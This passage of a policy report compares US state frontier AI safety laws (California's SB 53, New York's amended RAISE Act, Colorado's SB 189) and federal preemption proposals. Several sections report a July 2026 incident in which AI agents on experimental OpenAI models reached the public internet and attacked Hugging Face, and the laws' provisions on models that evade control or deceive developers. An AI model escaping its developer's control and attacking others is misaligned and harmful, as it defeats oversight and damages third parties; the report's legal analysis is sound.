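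Deciding what counts as equivalent may be difficult. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the state laws with the Great American AI Act, the federal draft from June 2026. The draft would give developers 15 days to report an incident, which matches California's limit but is five times as long as New York's and Illinois's. Its definition of an incident does not require actual harm, so the theft in the example could be reportable under the draft even though it isn't under any of the state laws. But the draft leaves out models that deceive their developers. A state agency would have to decide whether a rule that is stricter in one respect and weaker in two others is equivalent overall.

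SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body, or where federal law preempts it. The preemption clause changes little, since the Supremacy Clause would have the same effect. The act's severability clause is more useful because it keeps the remaining provisions in force if one of them is invalid. If Congress preempted only incident reporting, for example, California's framework duty should remain in force.

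California and Illinois themselves preempt city and county rules on frontier AI. California's SB 53 overrides local rules adopted since January 1, 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and Illinois reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state.

### SB 53's first year

SB 53 is the only one of the three laws with any record of compliance, and so far that record is short and disputed. xAI's framework is the usual example of a thin one, and Bullock criticizes it as cursory. If he is right, a developer can comply with the act's central duty while telling the public very little.

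OpenAI has run into trouble with a more specific document, the Frontier Governance Framework it published in May 2026. The framework commits OpenAI to assessing each new model for four kinds of risk: cyber offense, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI is supposed to assign each model a risk tier from one to three in every category, and each tier has its own safeguards.

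Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing tiers for any of them. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleged in September that the company had broken SB 53 at least three times during the year. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, said of developers under the law, "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," but the law requires them to follow the rules they choose.

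OpenAI says it is confident it complies. It published evaluations of these models, but under an older internal policy, its Preparedness Framework. The company calls that policy the foundation of its approach and says the newer document explains how its practices align with regulatory requirements.

This defense is plausible for cyber risk, where OpenAI rated Astra "critical", its highest level. It is weaker for loss of control, which the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework does not assess. SB 53 explicitly lists evading a developer's control as a danger, and it requires developers to summarize the assessments they make under their frameworks. OpenAI should have summarized this assessment if it made one, and it seems to have departed from its own framework if it did not. A court might still accept that the older evaluations were close enough.

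The Midas Project had made a similar allegation in February about GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and OpenAI denied that one too (Nolan, 2026). Watchdogs can publicize such complaints, but only the attorney general can sue for SB 53's fines. The allegations show one benefit of the law, since outsiders could compare OpenAI's conduct with a commitment the company was required to publish.

Much less is known about incident reports, which developers and members of the public can file through an online portal. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page describes the portal but gives no figures. People cannot obtain the reports through public records requests. The state may share them with legislators and the governor, possibly with redactions, according to CalMatters (2025). Cal OES's first anonymized summary is due on January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report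 Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

SB 53 might not have required OpenAI to report the largest known AI incident of 2026. In July, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models got onto the public internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. SB 53 counts loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Without an injury or catastrophic harm, OpenAI would have had to report the attack only if its agents had deceived the company to evade its controls, in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

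California Attorney General Rob Bonta still announced a formal investigation into the incident in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued in November, alleging that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without proper safeguards and answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026).

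The first page of the complaint cites California's unfair competition law and a public nuisance provision, but not SB 53's penalty section. The two it cites are generally applicable laws, which savings clauses in preemption bills often protect. Congress could therefore override SB 53 and still leave California able to bring a case like this one. But the state would have to build that case after the harm occurred, without the published commitments and incident reports that SB 53 requires.

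## How New York rewrote the RAISE Act to match California's law

New York's frontier AI law resembles California's SB 53 because Governor Hochul insisted on it. The bill that the state legislature passed in June 2025 was stricter than SB 53 and used different definitions. Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to replace nearly all of its text, including its ban on releasing dangerous models. The deal's defenders say it spares companies from conflicting state laws, the main complaint behind the push for federal preemption. Its critics say it gave the industry much of what it wanted from preemption without an act of Congress.

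### Chapter amendments and the December 2025 deal

A New York governor who objects to parts of a bill can negotiate changes with the sponsors and legislative leaders, sign the original bill, and rely on the legislature to pass the changes in a second bill, known as a chapter amendment. Chapter amendments range from technical fixes to changes that greatly weaken the bill, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

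Both houses passed RAISE on June 12, 2025, but it did not reach Governor Hochul until December 9, according to Plural Policy's *S 6953*. Lapowsky reported in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* that Hochul responded with a redline, or marked-up copy, that replaced the bill's entire text with California's SB 53, with minimal changes. One person who had seen the redline complained that California's law "was always meant to be a floor" and would now become the ceiling.

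The talks seemed deadlocked at first, but the sponsors, State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, won back a few provisions, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). Hochul signed the June text on December 19. Gounardes introduced the chapter amendment, S. 8828, on January 8, 2026, and Hochul signed it on March 27 as Chapter 96 of that year's laws, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828*.

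The June text was due to take effect on March 19, 2026, 90 days after it became law. The amendment that moved the date to January 1, 2027 did not become law until March 27. Read literally, the statutes therefore banned the release of unreasonably dangerous models for about a week. The attorney general seems unlikely to sue over that week, since the legislature had already voted to repeal the ban.

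### The old and new wording

The table compares the New York State Senate's texts of the act as passed (*Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025) and the amendment (*S. 8828*).

| Point | As passed, June 2025 | As amended, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a dangerous model | A large developer "shall not deploy a frontier model" if this would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm" | No ban; the developer must describe how it reviews risks and safeguards "as part of the decision to deploy" |
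| Who has the main duties | Developers that have spent "over one hundred million dollars in compute costs" on training frontier models | Frontier developers with yearly revenues "in excess of five hundred million dollars" |
| Which models count | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, and some smaller models trained from them | All general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations |
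| Harm | "Critical harm": death or serious injury of "one hundred or more people", or at least $1 billion in damage | "Catastrophic risk": death or serious injury of "more than fifty people", or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident |
| Largest fine | $10 million for a first violation, $30 million for a later one | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for a later one |
| Reporting deadline | "Within seventy-two hours", to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division | "Within seventy-two hours", to the new office; 24 hours to a suitable authority if there is imminent danger |
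| Oversight office | None | "An office within the Department of Financial Services", with power to write rules |
| Effective date | "The ninetieth day after it shall have become a law" | "January 1, 2027" |

The biggest loss was the ban on releasing dangerous models. The June text defined "deploy" to include using a model, so the ban would have covered a company's own use of a dangerous model as well as its public release, with exceptions for development and testing. A separate clause required "appropriate safeguards" against unreasonable risk, and the attorney general could have asked a court to stop a violation, not just fine the company. The amended act contains none of these provisions. A developer whose tests reveal a catastrophic risk can still release the model if it summarizes the results and did not commit in its framework to withholding such a model.

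In her approval memo, Hochul objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The objection had merit, because the June text did not define "unreasonable risk" or "appropriate safeguards" and gave no agency the power to do so. Courts routinely judge what is reasonable in negligence cases, but they have little precedent for frontier models. Still, the deal created an office that can write rules, and the legislature could have asked that office to define these terms instead of deleting them.

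The amended act reduces duties for some developers and adds them for others. A startup that had spent $150 million training a frontier model but had little revenue would have faced every duty in the June text, but under the amended act it has only the lighter duties of a smaller developer. The June text would not have covered a company with $800 million in revenue that trained its only frontier model for $60 million, but the amended act does. Cases like the second should become more common as computing gets cheaper.

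The June text also covered knowledge distillation, in which a developer uses a large model to train a smaller one with similar abilities. One of Lapowsky's sources said that dropping this provision "let China off the hook", because the Chinese company DeepSeek had reportedly trained models this way. That probably overstates the loss, because even the June text applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. A company that distilled its models cheaply might have been exempt anyway.

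The sponsors kept their 72-hour deadline, but it now applies to far fewer events. Under the June text, the theft of model weights or a model acting without a user's request counted as a safety incident if it gave "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm. The hypothetical developer whose weights were stolen might have had to report the theft even if nobody was hurt. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents would probably have counted too, if the models were large enough. Under the definition New York copied from California, the state might not learn of either event.

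In other respects the amended act is stronger than the June text. Its threshold for deaths and injuries is half as high, and it explicitly covers models that evade human control. Smaller frontier developers, which had no duties under the June text, must now publish basic facts about their models and report incidents. Large frontier developers must send the state a summary of any assessment they make of the risks from using their models internally.

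### What New York requires that California does not

The main extra requirements in New York for a large developer that already complies with SB 53 are to register, help pay for the new office, report incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days, describe its safeguards in more detail, and follow any further rules the office writes. Fines for repeat violations can be three times as high as California's.

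Unlike SB 53, New York's act has no whistleblower protections. The version that the New York State Senate printed on June 3, 2025 included them, along with yearly independent audits. Legislators removed both before passing the bill, so neither removal was a concession to Hochul. According to MultiState, Bores's office believed New York's labor law already covered most of the conduct in the whistleblower section.

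New York's Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust (DIGIT) opened its registration portal on November 10, 2026, and large developers have until January 1, 2027 to register, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). A week after the portal opened, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

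How far New York's law diverges from California's will depend partly on DIGIT's rules. Hochul has said that the state could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). That would most likely take a new law, since a kill switch is neither a reporting requirement nor a way to carry out the act's existing provisions.

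### Does alignment weaken the case for preemption?

Hochul presented the final law as "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states", according to Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. If state laws have similar requirements, a company can write one framework for all of them, and a federal law that overrode them would save it little work. OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, called the combination of New York and California "a big step in the right direction", though he still preferred a single federal standard.

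A company can meet both laws by following the stricter one. George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center expects many frontier companies to do this, which is one reason it thinks California, New York and Illinois may shape national policy.

But any state can depart from the shared text whenever it chooses. Bores said New York's final law proved that SB 53 "is not the ceiling on AI safety", and Gounardes called the New York law the strongest in the country. Illinois then added audits. Companies that want preemption can reasonably reply that they still face changing requirements if each new state adds to the shared text. Matching state laws can also help the case for preemption. Lapowsky reported that some people had already floated SB 53 as a possible national standard, and Congress would find it easier to impose a national standard as a ceiling if state laws went little beyond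 it.

Dayen, a critic of the deal, argued in *The American Prospect* that Hochul's rewrite might make federal preemption efforts "obsolete", since technology companies were getting weaker rules from the states themselves. Large developers already had to follow SB 53, so a copy of it would mainly let a second attorney general punish violations. One of Lapowsky's sources saw little difference between signing the redline and vetoing the bill.

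The critics are right about what New York gave up. The June text limited what developers could do, while the final act mostly requires them to explain their practices and abide by them. The change also leaves more of the act open to preemption. Under one-to-one preemption, a federal transparency law would have left New York's release ban in place because the federal law would have had no matching provision. The same federal law could now displace most of what remains of RAISE.

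Hochul's reasons are less clear, but she faced pressure. In the week of the redline, President Trump was promising an executive order against state AI laws. That same week, the super PAC Leading the Future released an advertisement attacking Bores, who was running for Congress, over what it called a "chaotic patchwork of state rules". The super PAC's funders included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Dayen reports that the investor Ron Conway, who opposed the bill, and the trade group Tech:NYC had recently held fundraisers for Hochul.

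None of this proves the pressure worked. The claim that the super PAC scared her comes from an anonymous source who described it as a gut reaction. Bores had also held a fundraiser for her that raised $250,000, and her spokesperson said donations did not influence her decisions. Lapowsky's sources also said that her redline went further than Tech:NYC had asked, and that the group preferred some of RAISE's wording to SB 53's.

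The threat of preemption is an even weaker explanation. Copying California offered New York little protection, because SB 53 was itself "a top target in Washington", according to The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*. Hochul signed the bill eight days after Trump issued his order, though she could have let it die by doing nothing until the end of the year.

The deal also did not end the campaign for preemption, which the White House was still pursuing when Hochul signed the amendment. One reason is that frontier laws are a small part of the patchwork of state AI laws that companies complain about. By MultiState's count, state legislators introduced well over 1,000 AI-related bills in 2025 and enacted more than 100. New York alone enacted ten, including RAISE and laws on companion chatbots, rent-setting algorithms and synthetic performers in advertising. Matching RAISE to SB 53 did not harmonize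 the other nine with other states' laws.

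## Frontier safety laws and algorithmic discrimination laws as targets of preemption

Some of the loudest business complaints about state AI laws concerned Colorado's 2024 act on algorithmic discrimination, in which the use of an AI system unlawfully disadvantages people because of race, sex, age, disability or another protected characteristic. The act was the only state law that President Trump singled out in his December 2025 order. But the draft Great American AI Act would override state laws on the development of AI models, which would end the frontier laws and probably leave in place most rules on how employers, landlords and lenders use AI.

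### Colorado's 2024 act and its replacement

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered AI systems that make, or are a substantial factor in, a "consequential decision" about a Colorado resident, regardless of how much computing power went into the system. These are decisions about jobs, education, loans, housing, insurance, health care, legal services and essential government services. Young, McKennie and Hereford (2025) write in *Unintended Costs*, a study for the pro-business Common Sense Institute, that the law would cover software that screens résumés or sets insurance rates, but not a spelling checker or an app that recommends movies.

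Suppose a Denver company with 200 employees buys software that ranks job applicants. Under the 2024 act, the company and the software's developer would have had to take reasonable care to protect applicants from foreseeable discrimination. The developer would also have had to document the software's training data, its limits and how the developer tested it for bias. The employer would have needed a risk management program and a yearly assessment of whether the software might discriminate. It would also have had to tell applicants about the software in advance, give rejected applicants the main reasons, let them correct wrong data, and offer an appeal, with human review where feasible. An employer with fewer than 50 staff could have avoided the risk program and the yearly assessment under certain conditions, but not the notices or the duty of care. Fines could have reached $20,000 per violation,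 according to a fiscal note from the Colorado General Assembly.

The act never took effect. Governor Jared Polis had signed it with reservations and urged legislators to "significantly improve" it first, according to the National Law Review. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 30, 2026. In April, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it, arguing that the term "algorithmic discrimination" was unconstitutionally vague, according to CFO Dive. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on April 27. Less than three weeks later, Polis signed a replacement, SB 189, which had passed the state Senate 34–1 and the House 57–6.

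SB 189 drops the duty of care, the risk programs and the yearly assessments, along with every reference to algorithmic discrimination. The remaining provisions mostly give rights to the people affected, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The Denver employer must tell applicants that it uses the software. Within 30 days of rejecting someone, it must explain in plain language what part the software played. The applicant can correct wrong data and ask for a human to reconsider. The software's developer must tell the employer about its intended uses, known limitations and categories of training data.

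Ordinary discrimination law still applies, and SB 189 sets out how courts should divide the blame between developer and employer in discrimination cases. It also voids contract clauses that make someone else pay for a company's own discriminatory use of these tools, according to Holland & Knight (2026). It should take effect on January 1, 2027, although xAI's lawsuit could delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

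### How many companies each kind of law covers, and at what cost

The Denver employer has no duties under any of the frontier laws. Under New York's RAISE Act, companies that only use other developers' models or build applications on them are not frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. Both kinds of law can still apply to a single product. If the ranking software runs on an OpenAI model, California's law covers how OpenAI manages catastrophic risk, and Colorado's covers how the employer treats applicants.

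| Point | Frontier laws | Colorado's 2024 act | Colorado's SB 189 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm at issue | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident | Unlawful discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending | Automated decisions that people can't understand, correct or challenge |
| Stage regulated | Training, testing, release and the developer's internal use | Mainly use, with substantial duties for developers | Mainly use, with a documentation duty for developers |
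| Companies covered | Roughly five to eight large developers, by Brookings' count for California | Most employers with a connection to Colorado, according to Young and colleagues | Companies that use or supply automated tools for the listed decisions |
| What companies must assess | Catastrophic risk | Risk of discrimination, every year | Individual decisions, when a rejected person asks for human review |
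| Status in December 2026 | California's in force; New York's and Illinois's start in 2027 | Repealed before it took effect | Due to start on January 1, 2027 |

No official figure compares the cost of these laws, but Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, collected government estimates for a measure similar to each. California's privacy rules on automated decisions resemble Colorado's approach because they require businesses to notify consumers and let them opt out. Economists working for the state estimated that the rules would cover 13,082 to 52,326 businesses and that each would spend $21,874 to $32,810 in the first year, for a total of about $835 million.

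The federal measure most similar to the frontier laws is a reporting rule that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 but never finalized. The department expected the rule to cover at most 15 companies and require a combined 5,000 hours of work a year. Even at the $100.61 an hour that California's economists assumed for lawyers, that work would cost only about $500,000 a year.

The two estimates are similar per company. The federal rule would take each company 333 hours a year if it covered 15 companies, and California's would take 240 to 360 hours in the first year. The totals differ more than a thousandfold because far more businesses make decisions about people than train frontier models. Trade groups said the federal estimate was much too low, and Rinehart thinks official estimates are generally too optimistic. But the comparison would not change much even if both figures were several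 times too low.

*Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (Rinehart, 2025) gives a higher estimate for a single frontier developer, 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year. Rinehart got these figures by asking language models to read an early version of RAISE that still required outside audits, so they are little more than educated guesses. Even 2,810 hours would cost less than $300,000 at the same lawyers' rate, under 0.1% of the revenue of any company large enough to face the law's full duties.

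The estimates for Colorado's 2024 act are much more alarming, but they rest on assumed rather than measured compliance costs. Young and colleagues assumed that the act would raise production costs by 1% in six industries, and used an economic model to project that the state would lose about 40,000 jobs and nearly $7 billion in output in 2030. They mostly left out effects on consumers, including any benefit from less discrimination. Crenshaw, of the US Chamber of Commerce, reports that the Chamber extended this method nationwide and estimated a possible loss of 92,000 jobs. That is little more than twice the Colorado figure for a country with over fifty times as many people, so the results seem to depend heavily on the modelers' assumptions.

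### Which laws supporters of preemption attacked

In November 2025, the White House was preparing an executive order that targeted both frontier safety laws and algorithmic discrimination laws. Transformer's *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI* reproduces a draft dated November 19 that described a recent California law as "a complex and burdensome disclosure and reporting law" based on pure speculation about catastrophic risk. The draft gave no bill number, but Transformer identifies the law as SB 53. According to the full text in *Rumored Trump EO*, the next sentence accused Colorado's act of forcing developers to "embed DEI in their programming". The draft blamed such laws on people stoking fear of AI to capture its regulation.

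The order Trump signed on December 11, published as the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), dropped an earlier version's references to California and catastrophic risk and its accusation of fearmongering. It still mentioned Colorado's act, and said that the act's ban on algorithmic discrimination might "force AI models to produce false results" to avoid unequal effects on protected groups.

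The instructions to federal agencies hardly changed, however. Both versions directed the Commerce Department to look for state laws that unconstitutionally compel AI developers to disclose or report information, and the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard that would preempt conflicting state laws. These instructions still fit SB 53 well, because it mostly requires disclosure and reporting. The final order also listed subjects that the White House's proposed legislation should leave to the states. The list included child safety and the states' own use of AI, but not catastrophic risk or discrimination.

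A separate instruction, aimed at laws like Colorado's, required the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain when the federal ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that require changes to a model's truthful outputs. The FTC's proposed statement suggests that even SB 189 may be preempted, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026). Preemption seems harder to justify for SB 189 than for the 2024 act, because telling an applicant about a piece of software doesn't require anyone to change its outputs.

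The technology industry's campaigns paid much more attention to frontier laws than the final order did. Bloomberg Law's *Tech Groups Target NY AI Measure to Curb Public Safety Risks* (2025) reports that in May 2025 a coalition of trade groups and think tanks objected to RAISE as a "prophylactic, pre-deployment regulatory regime". Their letter, published by the R Street Institute (2025), asked legislators to target specific misuse instead of foundation models in general. CCIA (2025), a trade association that signed the letter, complained that RAISE would hold developers responsible for how other people used their models. NetChoice, another signatory, said the bill would add to a "growing patchwork" and might unconstitutionally compel speech.

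The super PAC Leading the Future also used the patchwork argument. Its leaders called RAISE "a clear example" of uninformed state laws that would slow American progress and help China, according to Newsio's *AI industry-backed super PAC targets New York Democrat in opening shot* (2025). The PAC had raised more than $125 million by February 2026, according to Axios' *Alex Bores, target of AI super PACs, rolls out AI plan* (2026). Another campaign group, the American Innovators Network, argued that RAISE would crush startups and hand the market to the largest companies. This claim is hard to reconcile with the June 2025 text, which applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing.

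SB 53 met milder resistance. OpenAI and Meta did not publicly oppose it, according to IAPP's *With SB 53, California puts AI disclosure requirements on the map*, though the trade group Chamber of Progress said it imposed "sweeping restrictions". Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* reports that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz objected to the bill's burdens and the precedent it would set for other states. In a letter quoted in the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, the California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet instead wanted it to focus on "model risk, not developer size", because smaller developers might also build dangerous models.

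Complaints about Colorado's 2024 act understandably came from a wider group of businesses, since it covered so many. *Colorado's AI-regulation missteps offer lessons for state and federal lawmakers* (2026), a Colorado Sun opinion article republished by the state's chamber of commerce, objected that companies couldn't tell whether the act applied to them. It also cited a report from the chamber's foundation that the act had helped drive technology companies out of the state. The act was never in force, so any such effect must have come from companies anticipating it.

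### What a ban on "development" laws would leave standing

The draft Great American AI Act would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. Development means roughly what a developer does before releasing a model, such as training and testing. Most requirements in the frontier laws concern this work. An employer that ranks job applicants isn't developing a model, so the act would seem to leave most rules on its conduct in place.

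Preempting state frontier safety laws but not algorithmic discrimination laws would give the most relief to a handful of very large companies, whose costs of complying with state law are small relative to their size. It would give much less to the thousands of employers and lenders that might have to follow different rules in each state. The distinction does make sense in another respect, because the draft includes its own safety rules for frontier developers but no substitute for state laws about hiring.

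A few commentators think the ban would reach only the three frontier laws and others like them, but Bullock expects it to "almost certainly" override SB 189 too. No existing preemption statute uses the ban's phrase "specifically regulating", so courts would have no direct precedent for interpreting it. Bullock predicts that they would look at what a state law does in practice, as the Supreme Court did when it treated a California ban on selling certain meat as a command to slaughterhouses. On this reading, the federal law would override a state law on the use of AI if companies could realistically comply only by changing how they develop it.

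SB 189 doesn't obviously fail that test. Its clearest link to development is that developers must describe the categories of training data, which they can do without changing how they train. Employers must provide the notices, corrections and human reviews once the software is in use, and the draft exempts "post-deployment activities". A court might strike down the documentation duty and leave the rest. Bullock's prediction seems too confident for the law as a whole, though the wording is vague enough that companies would probably have to wait for a court to decide.

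The 2024 act would have been much more exposed to preemption. It required developers to describe how they had checked training data for bias and tested a system before offering it, and some developers could have met the duty of care only by retraining their models. By scaling back the act, Colorado may therefore have made its law harder to preempt.

### Arguments for treating the two kinds of law alike or differently

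People who want to preempt both kinds of law mostly object to having fifty sets of rules, whatever the rules are about. The White House makes this argument in the December order. Representative Obernolte supported the 2025 moratorium, which would have covered both kinds. Andreessen Horowitz's worry about precedent also supports preempting both.

The patchwork argument is stronger against algorithmic discrimination laws than against frontier safety laws. An employer with 60 staff that hires in ten states could face ten different sets of notice and appeal requirements, and it is much less able than a large frontier developer to pay someone to track them.

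Rinehart would be especially suspicious of frontier laws, because he thinks models are the wrong thing to regulate. He argues that the danger of AI-assisted weapons lies mainly in access to the materials, and that people can misuse even a model that its developer has made safe. The coalition against RAISE similarly preferred enforcing existing laws against misuse. This is a reasonable argument about malicious users, but it doesn't help much when nobody outside the company is misusing the model. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were running in OpenAI's own tests, so a law that regulated only customers' use of AI would not have covered them.

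Others want the two kinds of law treated differently because they see frontier safety as a national problem. Anthropic wrote in its letter supporting SB 53, quoted in the California Legislature's analysis, that frontier safety is "ideally addressed at the federal level", but that AI would keep advancing before the federal government acted. Bullock would accept one-to-one preemption of the frontier laws but nothing broader, partly because broader preemption would turn groups with no stake in frontier regulation, such as child safety advocates, against the bill.

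There are good practical reasons for this position. A frontier model is much the same product in every state, while states already regulate hiring, housing and insurance. Under one-to-one preemption, Congress could replace SB 53 and leave SB 189 in place, because a federal audit of a developer's safeguards against bioweapons doesn't help a job applicant in Denver who wants a person to review her application.

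## Bans on state AI laws that offer no federal safety rules

The moratorium that the House of Representatives passed in May 2025 was the broadest attempt so far to override state AI laws, and it contained no federal rules for frontier developers. If it had become law that summer, California could still have passed SB 53 and New York could still have passed the RAISE Act, which were both bills at the time, but neither state could have enforced its law until 2035.

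### How the moratorium would have applied to frontier laws

The House text, reproduced in AGORA's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 43201* (2025), barred states from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems "entered into interstate commerce". A court would probably have applied it to SB 53 as follows:

1. Frontier models are AI models under the bill's definition, which covered any software component that uses computational, statistical or machine-learning techniques to turn inputs into outputs.
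2. SB 53 regulates those models. California could have argued that it only regulates what companies publish, but the moratorium's exemptions listed "documentation" among the requirements that a law could place on AI models. Frameworks and transparency reports are documentation.
3. Frontier models are in interstate commerce, since developers sell access to them nationwide. California might have saved its rules on internal use, because a model that has never left the company has arguably not "entered" commerce.
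4. None of the exemptions fits SB 53.

To qualify for the main exemption, a law had to pass three tests. Its primary purpose and effect had to be removing legal obstacles to AI or speeding up its adoption. It could not impose substantive requirements on AI unless they came from federal law or from a generally applicable law that treated comparable non-AI systems the same way. Any fee had to be reasonable, based on costs, and the same for comparable systems. SB 53 fails the first two tests. New York's amended act fails those two and also the third, because it makes only large frontier developers pay toward the cost of overseeing them.

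A second exemption protected any provision "to the extent that" violating it carried a criminal penalty. SB 53 and RAISE rely on civil fines, so the exemption would not have covered them as written. But at least under the House version, a state that wanted to keep its frontier law could have made violations a crime.

In *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation*, a paper for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Haykel (2025) also concluded that the moratorium would curb laws like RAISE. Haykel describes the protection for generally applicable laws as a separate exemption, but the bill joined the three tests with "and", so an ordinary fraud statute would literally have had to promote AI to qualify. Courts might have avoided this odd result by deciding that fraud law doesn't regulate AI.

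Senators rewrote the moratorium several times, partly to fit the rules for budget bills. The main versions differed in what they spared:

| Version | Length and mechanism | State laws spared |
|---|---|---|
| House bill, May 2025 | Ten years, as a direct ban | Laws that promote AI and pass the other tests; provisions with criminal penalties |
| Senate draft, June 5, 2025 | Ten years, linked to federal broadband grants | Much the same, with common law (judge-made law such as negligence) named as generally applicable, but no exemption for criminal penalties |
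| Blackburn–Cruz compromise, June 2025 | Five years, linked to broadband grants | Adds generally applicable laws on subjects such as deceptive practices and child safety, if they put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI |

None of the three versions made an exception for catastrophic risk. The June 5 draft, printed in TCAI's *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025), contained a flat ban on enforcement as well as a condition on broadband funding. Alvarez (2025), in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, a report for the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that this ban would have applied whether or not a state took the new money. If so, a state could not have kept its frontier law by giving up the grants. Later drafts tied the ban more closely to the funding. It remained unclear whether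 a state that refused the terms would lose only its share of a new $500 million or also its share of the existing $42.5 billion program.

A ban with no federal rules also raises a constitutional question. Alvarez argues that the moratorium would have violated the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers not given to the federal government. Her best examples are rules about how a state's own courts use AI, and the argument is much weaker for SB 53, which regulates companies that do business nationally. A closer precedent is *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), in which the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that stopped states from legalizing sports betting. The Court held that Congress can regulate private parties but can't give orders to state legislatures. It distinguished the airline deregulation law, which is also worded as a command to states but gives airlines a right to set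 fares without state interference. Congress could similarly argue that an AI moratorium gives developers a right to build models free of state AI rules.

The courts never had to decide, because the Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. Alvarez, who opposes preemption, attributes the result to flaws in drafting and procedure rather than near-unanimous opposition to the idea. Other supporters of state laws often cite the vote as proof that preemption has no support, as Jones (2026) does in *Statement* for the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group. Alvarez's reading seems more accurate, since Republican leaders were trying again less than five months later.

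### The defense bill and the White House recommendations

The next attempt came in November 2025, when House Majority Leader Steve Scalise wanted to add preemption to the annual defense bill. Supporters released neither the text nor an outline of its scope and length, according to MacKenzie in *Last-Minute AI Law Preemption May Sneak into the NDAA*, so nobody outside the negotiations could tell whether it would have spared frontier laws or replaced them. Bullock suspected at the time that it would resemble the moratorium because it appeared so late. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025) reported that Scalise conceded on December 2 that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption.

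The White House published its next proposal, the *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), on March 20. Its recommendations to Congress run to about three pages and contain no statutory language. The White House asks Congress to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens". States would keep their generally applicable laws, their zoning powers over data centers, and control over their own use of AI. But they could not regulate AI development, which the White House calls "an inherently interstate phenomenon with key foreign policy and national security implications".

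Much of SB 53 and RAISE would probably fall under that description. Kraus (2026), in *White House AI Framework Proposes Industry-Friendly Legislation*, thinks SB 53's framework requirements are a more likely target than its incident reporting, which he treats as regulation of deployment. The distinction is less clear than he suggests, because developers can also lose control of models before release, as OpenAI did when its experimental agents attacked Hugging Face during tests. Even if Congress did not count incident reporting as regulating development, it could still decide that it was an undue burden.

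The White House also wants to stop states from penalizing developers for other people's unlawful use of their models. That would have little effect on SB 53 or RAISE, because they fine developers only for their own failures. It would have been a serious problem for the liability provisions of SB 1047, California's vetoed 2024 bill.

The recommendations include federal rules on some subjects. For example, AI services that minors are likely to use would have to check ages and reduce the risks of sexual exploitation and self-harm. For frontier models, however, the only recommendation is that national security agencies should have the technical capacity to understand the models' capabilities and should plan for any concerns, partly by consulting developers. Developers would have no new obligations. The White House also opposes creating a federal body to write AI rules. State rules on catastrophic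 risk would therefore lapse without a replacement. This is hard to reconcile with the White House's own argument for preemption, because if AI development has serious national security implications, that is a reason for federal rules as well as for preempting state ones.

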